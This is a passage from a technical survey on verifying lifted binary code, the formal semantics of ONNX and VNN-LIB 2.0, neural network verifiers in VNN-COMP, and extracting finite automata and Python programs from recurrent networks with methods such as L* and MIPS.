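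Dasgupta and colleagues could check 1,349 instruction variants. McSema mistranslated 29 of them, and its developers confirmed all 29 errors. Six more checks timed out. The researchers settled four of these by removing irrelevant conditions from the query and the other two by reading the code.

`xadd` was among the 29, this time with two registers as operands. McSema saved the old value of one register, stored the sum there, and then copied the saved value into the other. This works unless both operands are the same register. If that register holds 5, the processor leaves 10 in it, but McSema's translation overwrites the 10 with the saved 5. Kim and colleagues had found an error in PyVEX for the same case, so all four lifters got some form of `xadd` wrong.

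To check whole functions, Dasgupta and colleagues built a reference translation by joining the validated translations of single instructions. They simplified both the reference and McSema's output with the same compiler passes, then tested whether the two had identical graphs of the dependencies between operations. This takes much less computation than using a solver to check an entire function. The test succeeded for 2,254 of 2,348 functions from a compiler test suite, and manual inspection showed that the failures were false alarms.

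Checking whole functions revealed no further errors in McSema. This suggests that most of the difficulty in lifting comes from the number and variety of instructions, and that combining them is the easy part, but combining them can still go wrong. When Dasgupta and colleagues deliberately made McSema emit instructions in the wrong order, the whole-function check caught the error, but checking each instruction alone would generally have missed it.

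These results depend on the two formal semantics, the solver, the compiler passes and the tool that joins the translations, all of which Dasgupta and colleagues trust without proof. They left out floating-point instructions because the LLVM semantics did not cover them.

### Proofs about lifted code

A proof assistant can reduce the amount of software that must be trusted, but how far depends on where the proof starts. The proof in *SafeJIT* (2026) is about a program that generates machine code while it runs, and it starts from the official Sail specification of RISC-V. Sail describes an instruction as a long series of register reads, memory accesses and bit operations. For each form of instruction, a lemma in the proof assistant Lean reduces this series to a single step, whatever the operands. The program and the code it generates need only 87 such lemmas, and later proofs use them without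 going back to Sail. The proof does not require trusting a hand-written lifter, but it still assumes that the processor follows the specification.

Griffin and colleagues start from BIL code that BAP has already produced, so any mistake in BAP's lifter carries over into their theorems. Their 11 examples give an idea of the effort involved. They contain 612 lines of RISC-V assembly in total, and the corresponding Isabelle files have 3,266 lines.

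*Formally Verified Lifting of C-Compiled x86-64 Binaries* (2022) presents a tool that works on much larger programs. The tool lifted about 400,000 instructions of Xen, which runs several operating systems on one machine. Its output includes invariants, which are conditions that hold whenever the program reaches a certain point, and the statements someone must prove to show that the lift is correct. Even with those proofs, the lift is correct only under assumptions that the tool lists.

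Bockenek (2023), in *Low-Level Static Analysis for Memory Usage and Control Flow Recovery*, a dissertation on the same approach, explains that such tools approximate because no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, exactly which parts of memory it uses. The tools compute an overapproximation, which must include all behavior that can occur but may also include behavior that never does.

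Memory is a particular problem because machine code has no variables, only addresses that the program computes as it runs. Verbeek, Shokri and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Binary-level Pointer Analysis*, found that about 28% of instructions in typical x86-64 programs write to memory. If an analysis cannot limit where even one write goes, it must assume the write could change anything, including the return address, which determines where the program continues after the current function.

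Their analysis keeps an abstract state σ, a partial description such as "`rdi` holds an address in the caller's part of the stack". Let γ(σ) be the set of machine states that fit the description. Let `step` be one step of the machine, and `step'` the way the analysis updates its description. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that

`if s ∈ γ(σ), then step(s) ∈ γ(step'(σ))`

If the description fits the machine's state before a step, the updated description fits the state afterward. A second theorem extends this to whole programs. The description stored for each instruction fits every state in which the program can reach that instruction, as long as the analysis has resolved the jumps along the way.

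Verbeek and colleagues applied the analysis to about 1.4 million instructions. It was precise enough to show that 99.6% of the functions analyzed leave their return address and other critical parts of the stack intact. They assume that the program runs one thread at a time and that memory accesses that only partly overlap earlier ones do not involve pointers. The proof covers the algorithm in Isabelle, but the experiments used a parallel version in Haskell.

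### What a correct lift leaves out

Even a lifter that makes no mistakes produces output that looks very different from the source code. *No Bit Left Behind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirrorball, a tool that lifts x86-64 programs to LLVM's representation and recompiles them for another processor. The new programs behave like the old ones, but in the lifted code the x86 registers are global variables and the stack is a block of emulated memory, so the reader is essentially looking at a simulation of an x86 processor.

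Such code is also long. The functions Dasgupta and colleagues tested had a median length of 18 lines in the source and 656 after lifting. A study presented at the programming conference SPLASH (2025) found that lifted code in this emulation style reproduces a program's behavior more accurately than code in a higher-level style, but is less suitable for analysis.

Types are missing too. The instruction `mov rdi, 0x602040` puts the number 6,299,712 into a register, and it does the same thing whether that number is a quantity or the address of some data. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, the semantics of x86-64 has no types, so it does not distinguish the two. The difference matters to anyone who edits the program, because when data moves, the number should change only if it is that data's address. *Verifiably Correct Lifting of Position-Independent x86-64 Binaries to Symbolized Assembly*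 presents a method for producing assembly code that people can modify and recompile, together with a certificate, and calls this only the first abstraction step in a longer chain of decompilation.

*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) extends proof up to C with a decompiler that reverses CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Unproved analyses generate candidate C code, and proved checks reject any candidate that does not match the assembly. For every program that passes, a theorem guarantees that each well-defined behavior of the C code is also a behavior of the assembly program.

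Even this does not recover the original source. The names are permanently lost. CompCert also puts a function's local variables that need a memory address into one block. This erases the boundaries between them, so DeCompCert declares a single variable the size of the block. Where it cannot infer the layout of a data structure, it uses an array of bytes. Its C code uses labels and `goto` instead of loops, though this is a limitation of the current tool, not a loss of information.

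Function signatures, which give the types of a function's arguments and result, strongly affect whether DeCompCert succeeds. With the exact signatures, it succeeded on all 3,173 test cases. Without them it succeeded on 59.2%, or 82.4% with longer searches and suggestions from other tools. Its first guess at a signature matched the original only 40.9% of the time. A wrong guess can still pass every check, because the theorem takes the chosen signatures as given. The theorem also relies on an unproved front end to read the assembly text. The proof therefore shows that the C code does what the assembly does under the chosen signatures, but not that it resembles what the programmer wrote.

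Purpose is harder still to recover. Griffin and colleagues compare two small functions that each reserve a block of memory and contain two calls to `free`, which releases it. The lifted versions differ only in the line number where the program continues after the first call. In one version the program skips the second call, and in the other it releases the same block again. The semantics of BIL is enough to prove that the second release happens, but to prove that it is an error, Griffin and colleagues had to add a model of how the memory allocation functions `malloc` and `free` should behave.

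The instruction set defines what each step of a program does, but an analyst has to learn what the program is for from its documentation, from the text it prints or by recognizing the algorithm. The payroll program's two instructions could also add a margin to the width of a page, and the proof that the lift is correct would be the same. An analyst can still answer many useful questions without knowing a program's purpose, for example by proving that a function never overwrites its return address.

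## The formal meaning of network operations and symbolic execution of a network

To prove that a function never overwrites its return address, an analyst needs an exact meaning for every instruction in it. Proving something about a network likewise requires an exact meaning for each tensor operation, such as matrix multiplication, ReLU or softmax. These operations have exact mathematical definitions, but the files that store networks and the software that runs them are less precise.

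### The ONNX format

Verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties of networks, mostly read networks from files in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file is close to an intermediate representation. It describes a graph in which each node applies an operator, such as `MatMul` or `Relu`, to tensors and passes the result on. Operators have no side effects, so a translator does not have to model anything like machine code's changes to the carry flag. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a verification tool, counted 193 operators, well under half the number of instructions in the base version of ARMv8.

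These operators are defined mostly in prose. According to ONNX's documentation, the normative specification of its semantics is a prose document. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) looked up convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. They found one sentence, which said that the operator takes a tensor and a filter "and computes the output". Other entries refer the reader to the documentation of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch for details.

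*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), a paper on aircraft software, is a little less critical of ONNX. It says that the format more or less has a mathematical semantics, but does not define what an operation should do when a result falls outside the range of the number type. By contrast, the wraparound and carry flag of the machine instruction `add al, 0x20` are defined, and they accounted for most of the difficulty in translating it.

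In 2024 a working group, now called SONNX (Safe ONNX), formed to write a precise semantics for a subset of the ONNX format. Jenn explained the motive in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk: software that runs a trained model must preserve the model's intended meaning, so the file must express that meaning unambiguously. Roy, Antony and colleagues noted in *VNN-LIB 2.0* in May 2026 that the group had not yet announced a release date.

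But the group has produced partial results. *Dependable AI*, a news post from member company Critical Software, describes two papers accepted for 2026 conferences. One gives a formal semantics for individual operators and the other for ONNX graphs. The code for the operator paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specifies each operator twice in Why3, a language for program proofs. An abstract version defines the mathematics, and a concrete version works on arrays in memory. Solvers prove that the concrete version satisfies the abstract one, and Why3 then translates the concrete version into C. So far the code covers only some of the operators.

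*TorchLean* (2026) avoids the problem by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean. As with instructions in LibRISCV, a network has one definition, and its meaning depends on the kind of number chosen for its entries. TorchLean also covers attention, and it specifies the fast versions that graphics processors run by requiring them to be equivalent to the ordinary formula.

Nothing about tensor operations seems to resist formalization, then. People have simply not finished the job for the format that everyone uses.

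### VNN-LIB 2.0 and network theories

A verifier needs a property as well as a network. The standard language for properties is VNN-LIB, and Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced its second version in December 2025. Without the line that gives the version number, a query for a network with two inputs and one output could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
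  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>  Y[0] 1.0))
```

The query tests whether two inputs of at most 1 can produce an output above 1. Users specify the violation they want to rule out, so `unsat` means the network has the desired property.

A query to an ordinary SMT solver is self-contained. Here the network is in a separate ONNX file, so a verifier can work on the file that engineers deploy. But the query has an exact meaning only if the file does, and ONNX keeps changing.

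Roy and colleagues get around this with what they call a network theory, a list of the things that any format for networks must supply before VNN-LIB can refer to it:

| Part | What the theory must define |
|---|---|
| Syntax | The number types, such as `float32`; the representation of tensors and models; a way to refer to the output of any node; which outputs are the network's final ones |
| Typing | Whether a numeral belongs to a type; the type and shape of a tensor, of a model's inputs and outputs, and of a node's output; whether two models have the same structure |
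| Semantics | The set of values in each type; the mathematical tensor that a stored tensor represents; the function that a model computes for any node's output; the meaning of comparison and arithmetic |

VNN-LIB 2.0 formally defines everything else in terms of these items. A query is true of a set of models if every assertion holds for some single input. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to check its consistency. VNN-LIB doesn't have to change when ONNX adds a number type, because only the theory for that version of ONNX is updated.

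This is a sensible way to organize the work, but it does not supply the missing semantics, because one of the items in the last row is the function that a model computes, which ONNX specifies only informally. The equivalent for binaries would be to formalize the questions an analyst may ask without defining the instruction set. The interface also doesn't require a theory to build that function from the meanings of individual operators, although any practical theory presumably would.

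Version 2.0 adds queries that involve several networks at once or place conditions on the output of a hidden node. An analyst can therefore ask whether a particular neuron's output ever exceeds 0.5, but the answer does not determine what the neuron represents.

### Real and floating-point arithmetic

Mathematical definitions of tensor operations use real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it therefore cannot represent odd integers, and the processor rounds them to a neighbor. This makes the order of additions matter:

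- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216.
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

The floating-point standard defines the result of each addition exactly, but the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A matrix multiplication may add thousands of products, and its mathematical definition does not specify an order because order does not matter for real numbers. Libraries use whichever order is fast, so the same ONNX file can give slightly different outputs on two machines even though neither processor makes a mistake. The compiled library does fix the order, so a lifter that handles floating-point instructions could in principle recover it.

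Many verifiers reason about real numbers anyway. Roy and colleagues point out that the verifiers' proofs may then fail for the network that actually runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 permits this only if the user accepts the risk by using the type `real` in the query. Formally, Roy and colleagues derive a second network theory from the first. Its only number type is the real numbers, and it interprets the same model file as a function on them.

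The difference causes trouble in practice. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, used to accept counterexamples that satisfied the query only approximately, within a fixed tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. One tool might prove that no violation exists while another submitted an input that violated the property only when the tolerance was applied.

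The organizers changed the rule for 2026. They now run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output satisfies its conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible, but that borderline results still depend on the software.

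### Lifting a network by hand

Suppose an analyst receives this network with no explanation:

`y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)`

It has one hidden layer of three neurons, whose inputs are x1 − x2, x2 and −x2. Symbolic execution works as it does for a binary, with each ReLU as a branch. A neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Three neurons have eight on/off patterns:

| x1 − x2 | x2 | −x2 | Path condition | y |
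|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | x2 > 0 and x2 < 0 | impossible |
| on | on | off | x1 > x2 and x2 > 0 | (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1 |
| on | off | on | x1 > x2 and x2 < 0 | (x1 − x2) − (−x2) = x1 |
| on | off | off | x1 > x2 and x2 = 0 | x1 − x2 = x1 |
| off | on | on | x2 > 0 and x2 < 0 | impossible |
| off | on | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x2 > 0 | x2 |
| off | off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x2 < 0 | −(−x2) = x2 |
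| off | off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x2 = 0 | 0 = x2 |

Two patterns are impossible, and two more occur only on the line x2 = 0. The other four each occupy a full region of the plane, and these regions together with the line cover the whole plane.

Within each region, y is a simple linear formula. Whatever the sign of x2, y equals x1 if x1 > x2 and x2 otherwise, so the network computes max(x1, x2). The table also shows that the last two neurons together pass x2 through the ReLU layer unchanged, since ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) always equals x2.

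A solver can confirm the result without the table:

```
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(define-fun relu ((v Real)) Real (ite (> v 0.0) v 0.0))
(define-fun y () Real
  (- (+ (relu (- x1 x2)) (relu x2)) (relu (- x2))))
(assert (not (= y (ite (> x1 x2) x1 x2))))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `unsat`, so no pair of real numbers makes the network's output differ from max. It only checks whether the network matches max, so someone first had to look at the formulas and think of max.

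With 32-bit floating-point numbers in place of `Real`, the answer would be `sat` because of rounding. If x1 = 1 and x2 = −16,777,216, the difference x1 − x2 rounds down to 16,777,216, and the network returns 0 instead of 1. If x2 is −16,777,218, the difference rounds up and the network returns 2. This satisfies the VNN-LIB query above, which requires an output above 1 from inputs of at most 1, so the query is satisfiable for this network with the type `float32` but not with `real`. The error is small for less extreme inputs. With x1 = 0.1 and x2 = −1000, for example, the network returns about 0.09998. So `max(x1, x2)` matches the equation exactly but the running network only approximately.

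### ReLU in a solver

A solver can represent r = ReLU(v) as a choice between two linear cases:

`(v > 0 and r = v) or (v ≤ 0 and r = 0)`

NeuralSAT, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, searches through such choices the way the SMT solver Z3 does. It picks on or off for some neurons, then checks whether the resulting linear conditions can all hold. If they can't, it records the combination that caused the contradiction. In the max example, it could record that the second and third neurons are never on together, which removes two of the eight patterns.

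Mixed integer programming, a standard optimization method, offers another encoding. Suppose v is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable z, which must be 0 or 1, then records whether the neuron is on:

```
r ≥ 0        r ≤ u·z
r ≥ v        r ≤ v − l·(1 − z)
```

If z = 1, the two conditions that involve v force r to equal v. If z = 0, the two conditions in the first line force r to be 0. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, uses this type of encoding for smaller networks.

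Both encodings leave the solver with up to 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Most of these may be impossible, but it is also hard to find out which.

A benchmark called SAT ReLU shows why no encoding is likely to remove the difficulty altogether. It turns 3-SAT problems, a famously hard type of logic puzzle, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes `ReLU(r − p − q)` outputs 1 exactly when this clause is false. Other neurons detect inputs between 0 and 1 so the query can exclude them. A verifier that could always settle such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly,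 which nearly all computer scientists consider impossible. Individual instances can still be manageable, and in 2026 four tools solved all 100 in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables each.

Practical verifiers skip most patterns by computing bounds. If both inputs of the max network lie between −1 and 1, then x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 2, so the first ReLU is between 0 and 2. Each of the other ReLUs is between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 3. These bounds prove that y never exceeds 4 without checking any patterns, but they are too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, which is also true.

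The bounds are loose because they ignore the fact that the same x2 appears in all three neurons. Many verifiers therefore use zonotopes, which keep track of such connections. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of all points

`c + Gε`, with every entry of ε between −1 and 1

Here c is the center and G is a fixed matrix. Quantities that depend on the same entry of ε vary together. Matrix multiplication turns a zonotope into another zonotope with no loss of precision. So does a ReLU whose input is positive throughout the set or negative throughout it, and such a neuron is called stable. For any other ReLU, the verifier must enclose the possible outputs in a zonotope that also contains some impossible ones.

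If the bounds do not settle the question, the verifier splits the problem on an unstable neuron, computes tighter bounds for each half and repeats. This is called branch and bound. Splitting the max example fully gives the four regions in the table. In each region, y is either x1 or x2, so it is at most 1.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a tool that generates benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with fewer stable neurons. In 2026 the two best tools solved all 120 instances of the Relusplitter benchmark, while two others, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, solved 108 and 94.

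### Softmax and attention

Softmax contains exponentials and a division. It has no on and off cases in which it becomes linear, so a table like the one for max is impossible. With two scores, the fraction for the first is

`A1 = 1 / (1 + e^(s2 − s1))`

A verifier can still bound the softmax fractions. If s1 exceeds s2 by between 1 and 3, A1 lies between about 0.73 and 0.95, and the other fraction lies between about 0.05 and 0.27. Taken separately, these bounds allow the two fractions to sum to anything from 0.78 to 1.22, but softmax always makes them sum to 1. A verifier that does not keep this constraint gets looser bounds in every later layer.

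Attention adds a second difficulty because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, first to compute the scores and again to average the value vectors. In an ordinary layer, one factor in each product is a fixed weight. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so a set representation that keeps every product has 768², or about 590,000, terms for each score, according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The paper's method avoids writing out these terms by computing bounds directly from the formula for the score, which takes about one second per sample.

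Some general verifiers also support softmax. PyRAT's developers say it supports softmax and transformers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They also say that its bounds account for floating-point rounding. The 2026 description limits this to runs on CPUs without a GPU.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

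VNN-COMP grew from eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, came from two researchers who had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
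| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

"Solved" means that the tool either proved a property or found a counterexample. The ACAS Xu result is progress because some of these queries originally took days and others never finished, while each now has a time limit of about two minutes.

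A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every query about it. Some of those queries let only one pixel vary, which presumably leaves most neurons stable. The transformer benchmark excluded queries that a basic method could prove, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty.

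They had also made the transformers unusually easy to analyze. The networks have only two or three layers with three attention heads, and they use batch normalization instead of the usual layer normalization. Layer normalization divides by a number that depends on the input, whereas batch normalization in a trained network only multiplies by and adds constants.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, and the competition counted them as correct. That result calls for caution because the benchmark contains few if any queries with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Verifiers have bugs, just as lifters do. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organizers want tools to eventually produce proofs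 that others can check.

Most of these properties are also narrow. A typical one is that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. A proof of this is useful, but it covers a tiny neighborhood of one image and does not describe how the network recognizes anything.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) wrote in September, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, that verifiers did not yet scale to a full language model, so they checked GPT-2 one layer at a time. They examined whether the auxiliary networks that researchers use to extract features still match the model when someone rewords the input. For a sparse autoencoder in layer 1, they typically proved that no coordinate of its reconstruction was off by more than 1 for any activation in the region they considered. Later layers had larger errors, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only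 cause.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise covers attention in GPT-2's first two layers, with five samples for each. For layer 1, its method carries information forward from the previous layer. Ladner and Althoff instead built a new region for each layer from the activations of reworded inputs. Such a region may miss activations that the earlier layers can produce, so their single-layer results do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

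## Extracting finite automata and Python code from recurrent networks

A verifier checks a property that someone has already written down, whereas program extraction has to produce the description. Researchers began with recurrent networks because they resemble finite automata. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the comparison to 1989 and the first extraction method to 1991.

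Here a "word" is any sequence of symbols, a "language" is a set of words, and a "regular" language is one that a finite automaton can recognize. The same paper cites Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organize its state space to correspond to the automaton for that language. A region of the state space that acts as one automaton state is therefore a good candidate for the working unit in these networks, but finding these regions is difficult.

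### Dividing the state space into cells

The simplest approach treats every distinct state vector as a state of the automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to study how a network learns to track whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. The network's next vector depends only on its current vector and the next symbol, so if two sequences lead to exactly the same vector, the network will process anything that follows them identically. The two sequences can therefore safely share one state in the automaton.

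Vectors in a trained network seldom coincide exactly, though. Two sequences that should be equivalent might leave a coordinate at 0.10 and 0.13, so an extraction method has to decide which vectors count as the same. Omlin and Giles proposed a grid in 1996. They divided each coordinate of the state vector into q equal intervals, which cuts the space into cells, and built an automaton with one state per cell:

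1. Start from the cell that contains the network's initial vector.
2. From that vector, feed the network each possible symbol and note the cell in which the new vector lands. These are the automaton's transitions.
3. When a vector lands in a new cell, keep it as the cell's only representative and repeat step 2 from there.
4. Mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts its representative.

With d coordinates there are qᵈ cells. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with eight coordinates, which give 256 cells when q = 2. Weiss and colleagues tried it in 2018 on networks whose grids had at least 2⁵⁰ cells, about a million billion. After 1,000 seconds the search was incomplete and the automata often had more than 60,000 states. They covered almost no words of length 1,000, because such words led to cells that the search had not reached. On the words they did cover they were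 often over 99% accurate, but this may only mean that nearly every vector was in a separate cell.

A grid also stays fixed once the search begins. If a cell groups vectors that the network treats differently, the method does not detect it. K-means clustering, which sorts a sample of vectors into k groups, has the same problem. The user must choose k, typically by trying several values and keeping the automaton that looks best.

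### The L* algorithm

Weiss and colleagues took another route. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) defines them as follows:

- A membership query gives a word and returns whether it belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query gives an automaton and returns whether it recognizes exactly the language. If not, the answer includes a counterexample, a word on which the two differ.

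The algorithm is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two strings u and v are equivalent if, for every ending w, uw is in the language exactly when vw is. According to the theorem, a language is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many equivalence classes, and those classes are the states of the language's smallest deterministic automaton.

Take the alphabet {a, b} and the language of all words that never contain `aa`. L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending tried so far. At first it tries only the empty ending, and the empty word (written ε), `a` and `b` all belong to the language. Their rows are the same, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample `aa`. L* then adds `a` as a second ending and fills in the table with more membership queries:

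| Beginning | With ending ε | With ending `a` | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept | 1 |
| `a` | accept | reject | 2 |
| `b` | accept | accept | 1 |
| `aa` | reject | reject | 3 |
| `ab` | accept | accept | 1 |
| `aaa` | reject | reject | 3 |
| `aab` | reject | reject | 3 |

The rows now show three different patterns, so the new automaton has three states. It is in state 1 at the start and after any permitted `b`, in state 2 after a single `a`, and in state 3 once `aa` has occurred. The table also gives the transitions. For instance, `ab` has the same row as ε, so reading `b` in state 2 leads back to state 1. This automaton is correct, and the next equivalence query would confirm it.

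Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, as Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*. Because L* chooses its own queries, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that both kinds of query get correct answers.

### Equivalence queries to a network

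A membership query is easy to answer by running the network on the word. An equivalence query is much harder because there are infinitely many words to compare. Weiss and colleagues think an exact answer is likely to be intractable, so they approximate one with a second automaton, built by dividing the network's state space into cells, as Omlin and Giles did. They start with the whole space as one cell and split it only when they have evidence that it is too coarse.

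To answer a query, their method walks through L*'s automaton and the cell automaton in parallel. If the two classify a word differently, the method runs the network on that word to see which is wrong. The word is a counterexample if L*'s automaton is wrong; otherwise, one of the cells needs splitting.

A made-up network with a single number as its state shows both the method and its weak point. It starts at 0.1 and accepts a word if its state is below 0.7 at the end. Its updates are:

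- `a` adds 0.4.
- `b` subtracts 0.37 if the state is at least 0.3, and otherwise changes nothing.
- Once the state reaches 0.7, it stays where it is.

The state after `a` is 0.5 and the state after `aa` is 0.9, so the network accepts `a` and rejects `aa`, as it should. Suppose L* has proposed the three-state automaton from the table. The check then proceeds as follows:

1. There is one cell. The initial vector, 0.1, corresponds to state 1 of L*'s automaton, but after `a` the vector 0.5 is in the same cell and corresponds to state 2. One cell cannot stand for both.
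2. The ending `a` separates states 1 and 2, so the method runs the network on `a` and `aa`. The network accepts the first and rejects the second, which agrees with L*. The cell is therefore too coarse, and the method cuts it halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, at 0.3.
3. The walk restarts. After `aa` the vector is 0.9, which is in the same cell as 0.5 but corresponds to state 3. The network again agrees with L*, and the method makes a second cut at 0.7.
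4. With three cells the two automata match, and the method accepts L*'s proposal.

If the network had accepted `aa` in step 2, the method would have returned that word to L* as a counterexample and left the cell unchanged.

But the proposal is wrong about this network. Each `ab` raises the state by 0.03. After seven, the state is 0.31, and another `a` takes it to 0.71, so the network rejects a 15-letter word that contains no `aa`. The walk doesn't find this word because it follows only one vector per cell. When it reaches 0.13, after the first `ab`, it has already explored that cell and goes no further. Weiss and colleagues say that a match between the two automata does not guarantee a match with the network, but every counterexample is guaranteed to be real because they check it against the network.

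Real state vectors have many coordinates, so the method makes the cuts with support vector machines, standard classifiers that draw a boundary with a wide margin. Each cut adds one cell, except the first, which divides the space along up to ten coordinates at once. The user also supplies one accepted and one rejected word. The larger first cut and the two words are meant to keep the method from settling too early. In the example, a one-state automaton and a single cell would both accept every word, so they would match immediately.

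### What Weiss and colleagues extracted

The first experiments used networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over two symbols that have long been the standard test. The method recovered the correct automaton from all seven networks, in under two seconds each. The next experiments used random languages whose smallest automata had ten states over three letters. With a 30-second limit, most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on words of length 1,000 they agreed with their networks 99.9% of the time. In a larger set of 54 networks trained on random languages, 36 extractions produced an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. One extraction stopped too early, with two states instead of the target's five.

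Balanced parentheses, with letters scattered among them, are a harder case. No finite automaton can recognize them at every depth, because it would have to count without limit. L* produced a series of automata that were each correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample added one more level, up to eight. Then the method found an unbalanced word that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training examples correctly. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton extracted from the same network handled nesting only to depth two after 400 seconds.

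Errors like this turned up in many networks with perfect scores on both training and test data:

| The network should accept | Words it wrongly accepted | Largest automaton reported |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | `25.net`, `5x.nem`, `2hs.net` | 134 states |
| Words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters among them | `aca11`, `blw11` | 118 states |
| Simple lists in square brackets | `[0,F`, `[S,N,0,` | 441 states |

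The email network had scored 100% on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, yet it accepted addresses without an @. The method found one, `25.net`, within seconds of starting, while random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. For the digits, L* produced the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. That automaton was short and readable but did not match the network, and the method needed another 85 seconds to find the counterexample `aca11`.

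From then on the automata grew quickly. The one with 118 states agreed with its network on the whole training set and on at least 99.9% of sampled words, but few people would call it an explanation. The email automaton was worse, with 134 states and nearly random accuracy. Weiss and colleagues argue that a large automaton means the network behaves in a complicated way, because L* separates two states only if some ending distinguishes them. That seems right, and it makes the method more dependable for finding errors than for translating networks, since it gives a short program only when the network has learned something close to one.

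Two later papers change how the automaton is extracted. L* has to try every symbol from every state, which is impossible if the inputs are vectors of real numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead use recorded examples to learn lattice automata, which can handle infinite alphabets. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* goes back to clustering the state vectors, but changes the network's architecture and training to make extraction easier. The goal is to produce accurate transducers, which are automata that output a string, rather than to explain an existing network.

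### From states to variables: MIPS

Even a correct automaton can be a poor description of a network. A network that adds the last two numbers it has read must remember the previous one, and with inputs from 0 to 99 its automaton needs at least 100 states, each with 100 transitions. A programmer would store the previous number in one variable and add the new number to it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover such variables automatically. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), turns a recurrent network into Python code. They present it as a proof of concept and eventually aim to turn AI models into programs that people can formally verify.

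MIPS uses recurrent networks in which small multilayer networks compute both the update, `f(h, x)`, and the output, `g(h)`, where h is the state vector and x is the input. It first searches for the smallest architecture that can do the task. Five numbers describe an architecture: the length of the state vector, and the width and depth of f and of g. This gives about 75 million combinations, which Michaud and colleagues rank mainly by depth and then by the length of the state vector. MIPS moves up the ranking in steps of increasing size, training five networks for each architecture it tries, until one network gets all of 65,536 test examples right. It then searches backward for a smaller architecture that also succeeds.

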